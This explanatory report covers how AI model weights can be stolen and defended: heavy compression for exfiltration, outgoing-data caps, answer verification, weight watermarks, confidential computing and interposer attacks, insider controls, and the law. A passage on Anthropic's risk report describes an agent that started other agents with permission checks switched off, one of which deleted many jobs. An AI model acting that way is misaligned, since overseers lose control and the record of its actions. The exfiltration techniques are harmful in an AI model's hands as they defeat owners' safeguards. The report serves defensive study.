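A model's size doesn't hinder a thief who can plug in a drive, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Size also gives small models little protection. Suppose Larkfield's claims handler has 30 billion weights, which take up 60 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy out the whole handler in six days. If Larkfield keeps its own training in a separate 500-megabyte adapter, the thief needs only that file and could copy it out in a little over an hour.

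### Compressing a model in order to steal it

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and can shrink them to about a quarter of their size with little loss. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work well and answer quickly. A thief can compress the model more heavily and repair the damage later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller this could make the file.

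The experiments assume a thief who has already broken into the server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access to the machine. The owner inspects outgoing traffic and limits its volume to what customers need. Part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so the theft fails if the owner detects it before all the weights have been sent out.

The method replaces each small group of weights with the closest match from a shared list and stores only the match's position. A group of eight weights normally takes 128 bits, but a position in a list of 256 entries takes 8 bits, or one bit per weight. Further rounds can store corrections. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model on ordinary text until its performance recovers.

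Brown and colleagues compared this method with AQLM, a leading way of compressing models for normal use. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Score after theft-style compression | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5% uncompressed) | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
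| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5% uncompressed) | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The small model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU at 1.15 bits per weight, which the paper rounds up to 16-fold compression. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The same training on random weights gave a score no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. But MMLU probably understates the damage. When predicting ordinary web text, the compressed model typically gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the original did.

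The larger model did much worse, losing 5 points when the file was only five times smaller and 22 points when it was eleven times smaller. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the small model got, so more training might have closed part of the gap.

Brown and colleagues nevertheless suspect that large models are easier to compress. For Llama-3-70B, they found that the rebuilt weights stayed very close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per weight, which would make the file 160 times smaller. They did not have the resources to run full tests on that model. Small errors in the weights do not guarantee a working model, so 160-fold compression is worth testing but has not been shown to work.

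Even with the weaker result, a thief could shrink a 2-terabyte file to a fifth of its size and smuggle it out in about 38 days at 10 gigabytes a day, which raises the chance of success from 13% to about 69%. The thief can also accept some loss of quality. A damaged copy of Larkfield's handler worth $44 an hour instead of $50 would limit Larkfield's price to $8, just as the imitation did.

To estimate the time a real theft would take, Brown and colleagues use a formula that simplifies to

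T = (M × c) / D

where M is the size of the model and D is the amount of stolen data that can leave each day. They describe c as the "multiplicative reduction" in size, which might suggest a number like 32. The formula works only if c is the fraction of the size that remains, in this case 1/32, which is the value in their list of assumptions.

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights, roughly the size they assume for GPT-4. If customers receive only text, a thief could take about 0.6 gigabytes a day under their most generous assumptions. At that rate, the full model would take 6,000 days, and a file 32 times smaller would take 188. If customers also receive pictures, much more data leaves the server anyway, so the full model would take 118 days and the smaller file less than four.

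The estimate assumes more compression than either Qwen2 model could undergo without getting clearly worse. It also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, however fast the thief works, and ignores the possibility that the owner notices the compression, which runs on the owner's machines.

### Limits on outgoing data

Brown and colleagues call a cap on outgoing data one of the most straightforward and effective defences. Halving the amount that can leave doubles the time a theft takes. The cap suits a digital worker that sends short texts. If Larkfield's handler returns 20,000 decisions a day at 5 kilobytes each, its customers need only 100 megabytes a day. With a cap of 200 megabytes a day, stealing the 60-gigabyte handler would take at least 300 days. If a thief first made it 14 times smaller, the theft would take about three weeks. Stealing the adapter alone would take only two and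 a half days.

A worker that produces pictures, speech or video needs a much higher cap. Its owner can keep the language model on different machines from those that produce these files, and limit the connection between them to text. The cap also has to cover every machine that holds a copy of the weights, because a strict limit on the customer-facing servers doesn't protect a backup on an ordinary office network.

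Brown and colleagues tried two ways of changing the weights to make them harder to steal. The first, training Qwen2.5-1.5B to resist compression, made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The second repeatedly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. But a thief can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically. In one test, a rearranged layer worked again after only tens of training steps, though recovering a whole model this way looked much harder.

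### Checking that the answers are genuine

A thief who controls a server could also try to send out parts of the weights hidden in normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model could have written those answers.

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the owner records each request, answer and seed, a second machine can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. Small rounding differences between runs could change only about 2% of tokens, so an answer that differs from the expected one at more tokens than that is suspicious.

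The second machine can check a finished answer in one pass, several times faster than writing it, and needs to check only a random sample. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on answers to 500 prompts from four open models. For the largest, with 30 billion weights, they calculated that a thief avoiding detection could send less than 0.5% of the information an unchecked server could send, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. They got this limit by counting the tokens the check would accept, so it doesn't depend on which trick the thief uses.

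If the check covered everything leaving the server, stealing the 2-terabyte model shrunk 16-fold would now take 2,500 days instead of 12.5. Few customers would want the model after nearly seven years. Rinberg and colleagues similarly argue that a model leaked very slowly may have no commercial value by the time the leak finishes.

False alarms could be a problem. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If honest answers are 500 tokens long, the first rate means up to five wrongly flagged tokens per answer, and the second means one in every twenty answers. An owner would have to combine evidence from many answers before shutting down a server.

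The method also assumes that the checking machine and its records are trustworthy, that the thief can't predict which answers it will check, and that the weights have no other way out. It doesn't hinder distillation, because a rival training an imitation on the model's answers wants genuine ones.

### Marks in the weights

Besides watermarking a model's text, an owner can hide a message in the weights themselves by changing them slightly. Brown and colleagues hid 128 bits in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where a copy was made. Adding them took a tenth of a second. If Larkfield put a different message in each server's copy, it could tell which server a stolen copy came from.

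After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits had changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. Brown and colleagues consider this kind of mark the most promising of the defences they tested, because it needs few resources and works reasonably well. But repairing their compressed models took between 50 million and a billion tokens, far more than the 1.2 million used to test the mark. They also didn't test whether the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

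The owner needs the suspect weights to read the mark. They would be easy to get if somebody posted them online, as happened with Mistral's model. But if a competitor runs stolen weights on its own servers and sells only the answers, the owner can't examine the weights, at least until a court orders the competitor to hand them over.

### Weights that only protected hardware can read

All these defences are meant for cases where the thief can read the weights on the server. Confidential computing is supposed to stop anyone outside the program that uses the weights from reading them. The owner keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside protected hardware, and the processor also encrypts its working memory.

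Suppose Larkfield rents servers from a cloud company and uploads its handler in encrypted form. A server starts a protected virtual machine, which is a separate computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key it never gives to the cloud company's software. The processor then sends Larkfield a signed report identifying the program it has loaded, a step called attestation. If the report matches what Larkfield expects, Larkfield sends the key that decrypts the handler.

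Most language models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia's version encrypts the connections between chips and produces a second report for the GPU. This is meant to protect the weights the whole time the model is running.

An administrator at the cloud company, or a hacker who has taken over its software, should then see only scrambled data. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that the report confirms which program the server loaded, not that the program is free of flaws. A hacker who took control of Larkfield's own program inside the protected machine could still read the weights.

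AMD's system also relies on whoever runs the building not to tamper with the hardware. That operator is usually the same cloud company whose software the system is designed to guard against.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

In the past two years, researchers have shown how much depends on that trust. Three of the attacks below use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

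| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and a device costing under €50 | Read and changed protected memory on older Intel servers |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access, control of the operating system and equipment costing under $1,000 | Extracted Intel signing keys and forged reports; also extracted keys from a protected AMD machine |
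| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit, control of the server's software and a $159 device | Read protected memory and forged reports on Intel servers; AMD's protection is also affected |
| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the server's software, with no physical access | Read and changed protected memory and forged reports on AMD servers |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, said that limited access to a server's motherboard was enough. The device works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the DDR5 memory in newer servers, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

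TEE.fail works because these processors always turn the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory can gradually work out which encrypted values stand for which data, and eventually recover a secret key. Chuang and colleagues could use a signing key from one Intel processor to forge reports on any computer. They also passed Nvidia's check with a GPU report from a different machine, while running the work without protection.

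A thief could therefore buy a server to attack instead of attacking the owner's. If Larkfield's system sends the decryption key to any machine with a valid-looking report, it might send the key to an ordinary computer belonging to the thief. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors already known to be in a secure data centre.

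The signed report alone doesn't show where a server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the customer checks a legitimate server but sends data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

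De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a device that makes some of the processor's writes to memory disappear (*DDRop*, 2026). The processor later reads the old data as if it were new, and the encryption doesn't expose the problem because the old data still decrypts correctly. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this is the first attack of its kind to work on DDR5. Fitting the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the person fitting it could be a rogue technician, someone tampering with the server during delivery, or an official with legal power to demand access.

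One of Intel's optional settings prevents DDRop from reading another customer's memory, but an attacker can still forge the report for their own machine. The attacker could then deceive an owner who relies on that report before releasing a key.

These attacks target the main processor and its memory, not the GPU that runs most of the model's computation. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's system, reports that sensitive data first passes through the protected virtual machine on the main processor. A thief might therefore steal the weights, or the key to them, before they reach the GPU. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted a model's weights by studying encrypted memory, so weights are at risk as well as passwords and keys.

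*Mior* (2026) is more worrying for an owner who trusts the data centre's guards, because the attacker only needs to control the host's software, and confidential computing is supposed to protect against that. *SKYFALL*, another software attack on AMD processors, can also recover data from protected virtual machines.

### Replies from Intel and AMD

AMD and Intel say their systems were never meant to stop interposers. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel also kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that, after Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a feature on some of its processors that can offer extra protection and urged customers to secure their machines physically.

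The position is reasonable for a server in a guarded building, where a stranger can't easily open the machine. It is harder to accept if the customer bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company. If the most likely thief is a technician at the data centre, the owner needs protection that neither company promises.

The weakness would also be difficult to fix. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the repetitive encryption that TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit is part of the processor's hardware, so the makers would have to change the design. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not correct this with an update. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable, though *TEE Anchor* notes that those in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack.

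AMD does sometimes fix problems it considers out of scope. In December 2025 it released updates against a different physical attack, which AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes. It also can't dismiss Mior or SKYFALL by arguing that the attacker has to open the server.

Confidential computing still makes theft harder, because a thief with a stolen administrator's password also needs a new software flaw, access to suitable hardware or a weakness in the owner's own program. Without confidential computing, the password might be enough to copy the weights from the server's memory. Larkfield would do well to combine confidential computing with a cap on outgoing data, since the two measures fail in different circumstances.

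### Models on customers' devices

An owner that puts a model on a phone or tablet or in a car gives up most of these advantages. The customer already has the file, so the owner can't slow its transfer. The customer also has physical possession of the hardware for as long as the device lasts. These models are also designed to be small. One with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up only 1.5 gigabytes.

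The best-known count of exposed models comes from *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021), which searched 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all, so anybody could copy them from the apps' files. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they examined, using fairly simple methods. An app has to decrypt its model to run it, and somebody who controls the phone can often copy the model then.

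Most of those models did narrow jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. The figures are good evidence that many developers left valuable files exposed in 2021, but they don't show how well today's apps protect the language models on newer phones. Many of these language models are open-weight, so a thief gains less by taking them.

Manufacturers are offering better-protected hardware for devices that leave the owner's control. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries AMD's November 2026 announcement of tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which run AI outside data centres. AMD says they can protect sensitive information against sophisticated physical attacks, which is more than it promises for its servers. This is AMD's own description, not the result of an independent attack. Such chips also don't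 help an app developer whose customers use ordinary phones.

Larkfield might want a version of its handler that assessors can use in a flooded town with no mobile signal. It could put a small public model on their tablets to sort photographs and take notes, and have the full handler make the payment decision once the tablets are back online. The assessors would have to wait for that decision, but a lost tablet would not contain the weights that insurers pay extra for.

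## Company disclosures and outside ratings: the protection in place

Encrypted hardware and limits on outgoing data are of little use if any engineer can ask for the weights and get them. Owners also need rules about who may access the weights, from which machines and with whose approval. Outsiders cannot easily see these rules, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies.

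### A departing engineer

Suppose one of Larkfield's engineers has accepted a job with a rival and wants to take the claims handler with her. She works on the part that compares photographs, so she has to request permission to read the weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company handles such a request. The employee identifies herself with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. At Larkfield, the second person might well ask why somebody about to leave needs the weights.

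Requiring approval from two people works best when few people have access. In Nevo's example of 50 employees who are each 98% trustworthy, requiring two willing people for a theft instead of one lowers the risk from 64% to 26%. With only ten employees, it falls from 18% to 1.6%. These figures assume that honest colleagues refuse every improper request. If they approve 10% of such requests without checking them properly, the risk for the group of ten doubles to about 3.3%.

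The engineer then turns to documents. If Larkfield separates its projects, she can open the photograph checks but not the payment rules or the ten years of settled claims. Her work laptop blocks USB drives and personal cloud accounts, which would have hindered Linwei Ding at Google. She can still photograph the screen or remember how the photograph checks work.

Larkfield might catch her through its logs if she usually opens 40 files a week and suddenly opens 900. A patient thief is harder to spot. Ding took 1,255 documents over almost a year, about 25 a week, which probably looked like ordinary work.

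Larkfield should cut her access to sensitive files when she gives notice and close her accounts when she leaves. It also has to replace any shared passwords she knew and any API keys she created for automated programs, since these often still work after a person's account is closed.

Vetting before she was hired could have exposed a false CV or a hidden business, but not an ambition she developed three years later. Repeated checks might do better. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a trial of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs among the security projects the company was considering that February, but Anthropic started with two others.

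### An intruder with a stolen password

A criminal abroad who buys the password of someone on Larkfield's customer support team can't use it without the employee's physical key and a laptop that Larkfield has registered. But a stolen access token still lets the criminal in if the system accepts it from any machine.

A stolen token is less useful if it expires quickly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is about the company's report, says that Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations.

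The criminal might next persuade the employee to open an attachment that installs a program. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its staff's machines. It says this restriction and its detection software block less sophisticated malware. A more skilled hacker would look for a way to misuse an approved program.

Even with control of the laptop, the intruder can reach only what the support team can, which should not include the model's servers. Hackers usually then search for more credentials. The owner can plant a few fake ones, and because no honest employee has a reason to use them, a single attempt is good evidence of an intrusion. An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get past the requirement for a second person's approval and the cap on outgoing data.

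Attackers may find it easier to get in through a supplier. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. They had access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and they did not obtain any model weights. This may be the same incident that Bloomberg reported that month.

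A key that expired every night and worked only for the model the contractors needed would have limited the damage. Narrow permissions are not always enough, though. Cursor's key at Fireworks could only read files, but some of those files contained other keys.

### Anthropic's treatment of insiders

Anthropic introduced many of these controls under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard it activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs. The standard was meant to protect model weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It was not meant to protect them against states that target Anthropic specifically, or against about ten other groups of similar ability.

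ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders, meaning those with no access to the systems that process weights. An employee who has access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as "sophisticated" and is outside the standard, even if she knows nothing about hacking. RAND's SL3 is quite different despite its similar name, because a system at that level should withstand an insider with access.

Until Anthropic revised its policy on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change limits what Anthropic claims more than what its controls do, since requiring two people's approval hinders the employees the standard now leaves out. But outsiders can't hold the company to protection it doesn't claim.

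In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, which had committed the company to whatever protections its models needed, regardless of what competitors did. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends stronger security, roughly at SL4, once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends controls that would stop even the chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff may use them.

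Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations alone, because if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that little in the new policy still binds the company, because it promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself. This is a fair complaint about the stronger protections, but the existing ones are firmer because Anthropic has promised to keep to the practices it describes or report noteworthy changes.

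As of August 2026, under the new policy, the risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders and states using newly discovered chains of software flaws, according to rud.is. Anthropic said that no leading developer, itself included, could reliably stop them. It also expects stealing weights to become more tempting as it makes distillation and anonymous accounts harder. An owner that blocks these easier ways to copy a model may therefore need to protect its weights better.

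### Promises, descriptions and tests

A company may promise to add a security control, say it already has one, or let someone test it by trying to defeat it. Only the test gives much evidence that the control works, and its result depends on how hard the tester tried.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that it had not asked for one on these reports. A separate annual check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures were adequate.

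Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, had access to private material when it examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the automation of research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic covered weight security in a different section.

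| Anthropic's measure | Status | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027 | Promised | The company's stated goal |
| Blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters | Described | The company's own account |
| General security management | Audited | Certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 |
| Monitoring of AI agents used by staff | Tested by an outsider | A METR employee attacked it for three weeks and found several new flaws |
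| Rewriting some of Claude's visible text to hinder imitation | Tested by the company | Models trained on the results gained less in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology |

The certificates are useful against common failures, such as accounts that stay open after people leave. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor checks whether, over a period of months, a company's controls operated as the company described. The auditor doesn't normally try to steal the weights. Anthropic also hires testers to simulate attacks, but it did not disclose in its 2025 report how far they got.

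Redactions make the descriptions harder to judge. Anthropic's August risk report lists ten controls on weights, including a cap on outgoing data, and redacts caveats about six of them without saying which six. Anthropic has a good reason, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but readers can't tell, for example, whether the cap covers every machine that holds a copy of the weights.

An incident in the same report shows the gaps more clearly. An employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing to alert anyone.

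Anthropic says new controls would very likely prevent a repeat, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set a goal of keeping central records of all critical development work by January 2027, and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

### Other developers

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. That promise covers insiders more broadly than ASL-3 does, but it doesn't specify particular attackers or a level of protection.

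The 2025 frameworks were more specific, but in different ways. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for some dangerous abilities and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. xAI aimed to stop motivated thieves without state backing. Meta said it would protect its riskiest models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves much to commercial judgement. OpenAI listed types of security controls for models with "high" capabilities. It had not yet set a standard for models with "critical" capabilities, and said it would halt development of any such model until it had.

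Companies often revise these documents, as Anthropic did, so the 2025 wording is a better guide to each company's approach than to its current promises. Independent ratings have a similar weakness. Experts grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index largely on published documents and questionnaire answers, so a company could improve its grade by explaining its security better, without making its weights any harder to steal.

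### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legally enforceable. It requires large developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a modest plan is easier to comply with than an ambitious one. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53 in separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce the company's better-known policy.

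SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A rival could therefore steal a model and take its owner's customers, and the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule. Anthropic (2026) proposes that future laws count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

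The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Companies can sign its code of practice to show that they comply, though Meta declined to in 2025. Signatories are asked to state which attackers they intend to resist, and must include insiders. Suggested measures include background checks for people who could read unencrypted weights, a register of every device that stores them, and outside security reviews. Signatories normally have five days to report a serious breach such as a theft of weights.

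METR (2025) has published an example company framework that anyone may reuse, based mainly on the code. It should save smaller developers some work, but a firm that adopts the text has still only promised to follow it.

The White House Accord of September 2026 might add more outside checking. Six American companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. In early December it was unclear whether those standards would cover the security of model weights.

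None of this helps Larkfield much. Its handler is far too small to fall under either law's rules on the most powerful models, so Larkfield's main legal reason to protect the weights is that trade secret law requires reasonable measures to keep them secret.

### The case against tighter security

Researchers work faster when they can open each other's files and run experiments without asking permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of how much other work a company might have to put off to change this. In April 2026 the company put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

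Isolated networks would reduce productivity more. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted they would be feasible within one or two years, and it postponed a study of them so that staff could work on more basic improvements. By October it had built prototypes, without matching physical security, to measure how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run some models for use in isolated environments soon. Its public roadmap gives no figure for this loss.

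Close monitoring can also make employees feel distrusted. Some may leave, taking their know-how with them, which is one of the losses the monitoring was meant to prevent.

These are good arguments against applying the strictest rules to everybody, but weaker ones against applying them to the weights. Suppose Larkfield's engineers make 50 requests a week, and each takes 20 minutes of staff time. At $100 an hour, requiring two people to approve each request would cost about $87,000 a year. If a theft would cost $90 million, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of theft by a tenth of a percentage point. It also protects honest engineers, because the approval record can clear them if something goes missing.

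Anthropic's argument about competitors setting the pace deserves more weight, but it applies less well to protecting model weights than to some other safety measures. A developer that protects its weights gets much of the benefit even if no other developer does. If it neglects them to save time, its model may end up with the careless competitor it was trying to stay ahead of.

### What a business customer can do

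A firm that rents a digital worker can protect its own keys and wrapper, but not the developer's weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that firms should expect attacks as a normal part of running an AI application and keep logs that let them work out afterwards what happened. They do not test whether the logs would catch a thief.

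An insurer that rents Larkfield's handler should give each program that uses it a separate key with an expiry date and a spending limit. A promptly enforced limit of $1,000 a day would have greatly reduced the loss to the victim whose stolen key was used to run up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours.

A business that writes its own fraud rules can run the most valuable ones in ordinary software outside the model. The model then receives only the result, so nobody can extract the rules by prompting it. If the business has fine-tuned a model, it should guard the adapter as carefully as a full set of weights, and delete the adapter from a hosting company's servers when the business stops using them.

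Deciding how long a provider may keep its records is harder. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because looking across many requests is the only way it has caught people using stolen keys against customers. But stored requests can also be stolen, as Notion discovered at Fireworks. An insurer could remove names and policy numbers before sending a claim, so the provider can look for patterns while holding less personal information.

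A small firm can also test its controls cheaply. It can create a dummy file the size of its adapter, ask a trusted employee to get the file out of the building, and see how long it takes anyone to notice. It can check whether the accounts and keys of the last few people who left still work.

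## Market data: how long a premium lasts

No public case isolates the effect of a model's theft on its owner's prices. The closest comparison is what happens to prices when a lawful substitute, usually an open-weight model, becomes available.

A lawful rival can advertise, sign contracts with insurers and keep improving its product, all of which would be much harder for a thief. Open-weight competition therefore probably pushes prices down more than a hidden theft would. But stolen weights are as good as the original on the day of the theft, while an open-weight rival usually isn't. Open-weight competition may not be entirely lawful either. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models depend heavily on spending by closed developers.

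### Prices in late 2026

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In June, LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gave a range of $10 to $50 for Fable 5. The price of Anthropic's top public model fell by about a fifth in five months, while the model improved.

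Most AI work costs far less. On OpenRouter, customers paid an average of $0.14 per million tokens in late November, down from $0.88 in early January, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The average isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's list price, because it includes a lot of repeated input, which providers discount.

Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in a mid-2026 test of office work, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 ranked first but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two comparisons that disagreed on cost, and concludes that one model can be cheaper than another only for a specific job.

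Companies that sell AI agents as workers often charge by the job. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, and Intercom has charged $0.99 for each customer query its Fin agent resolves. These prices are older, but they show how little of a worker's price may come from tokens. If a conversation takes 100,000 tokens at OpenRouter's average price, the tokens cost 1.4 cents. Halving the token price would save Intercom less than a cent per conversation, and Intercom would pass the saving on to customers only if a competitor forced it to.

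### How quickly a fixed ability loses its value

The research group Epoch AI has measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Suppose that, on the day somebody steals Larkfield's handler, work of the same quality sells for $32 an hour. The thief never improves the copy, which always costs $2 an hour to run. If the price of equal work falls at Epoch's rate, the thief can charge:

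| Months after the theft | Price of equal work | Thief's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32.00 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $16.85 | $14.85 |
| 6 | $8.88 | $6.88 |
| 12 | $2.46 | $0.46 |

If sales were steady, the thief would make 57% of the year's margin in the first three months and 84% in the first six. A cap on outgoing data that delays the theft by six months would therefore remove most of the commercial reason for it. Larkfield's own margin would shrink just as fast if it stopped improving the handler.

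The price falls fastest at first. Roodman and Bye found that it fell 66% a quarter when models first reached a level of performance, and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The theory predicts this pattern, but falling costs alone could produce a similar curve.

Other estimates differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold on one maths test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. At 5-fold a year, the thief would still have a margin of $4.40 an hour after twelve months.

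One reader of Roodman and Bye's post asked how much of the decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss to win customers. Another thought that the cost of completed work, including retries and human checks, would fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. If the second reader is right, a stolen claims handler would keep its value longer than the table suggests.

### The DeepSeek shock

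DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens for a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, which cost $60. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

Economists analyse such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return one would have expected from the rest of the market:

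abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market. The S&P 500 index fell about 1.5% that day. If Nvidia's β was 2, the market's decline would explain a 3% fall in its share price, leaving 14 percentage points unexplained. That figure may understate DeepSeek's effect, since worry about AI also lowered the index.

The timing makes the result hard to interpret. R1 had been public for a week, and DeepSeek had published the training cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, in December. Over the weekend, the main change was that DeepSeek got more attention, as its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Investors were also facing new tariff threats, a central bank meeting and results from several large technology companies that week.

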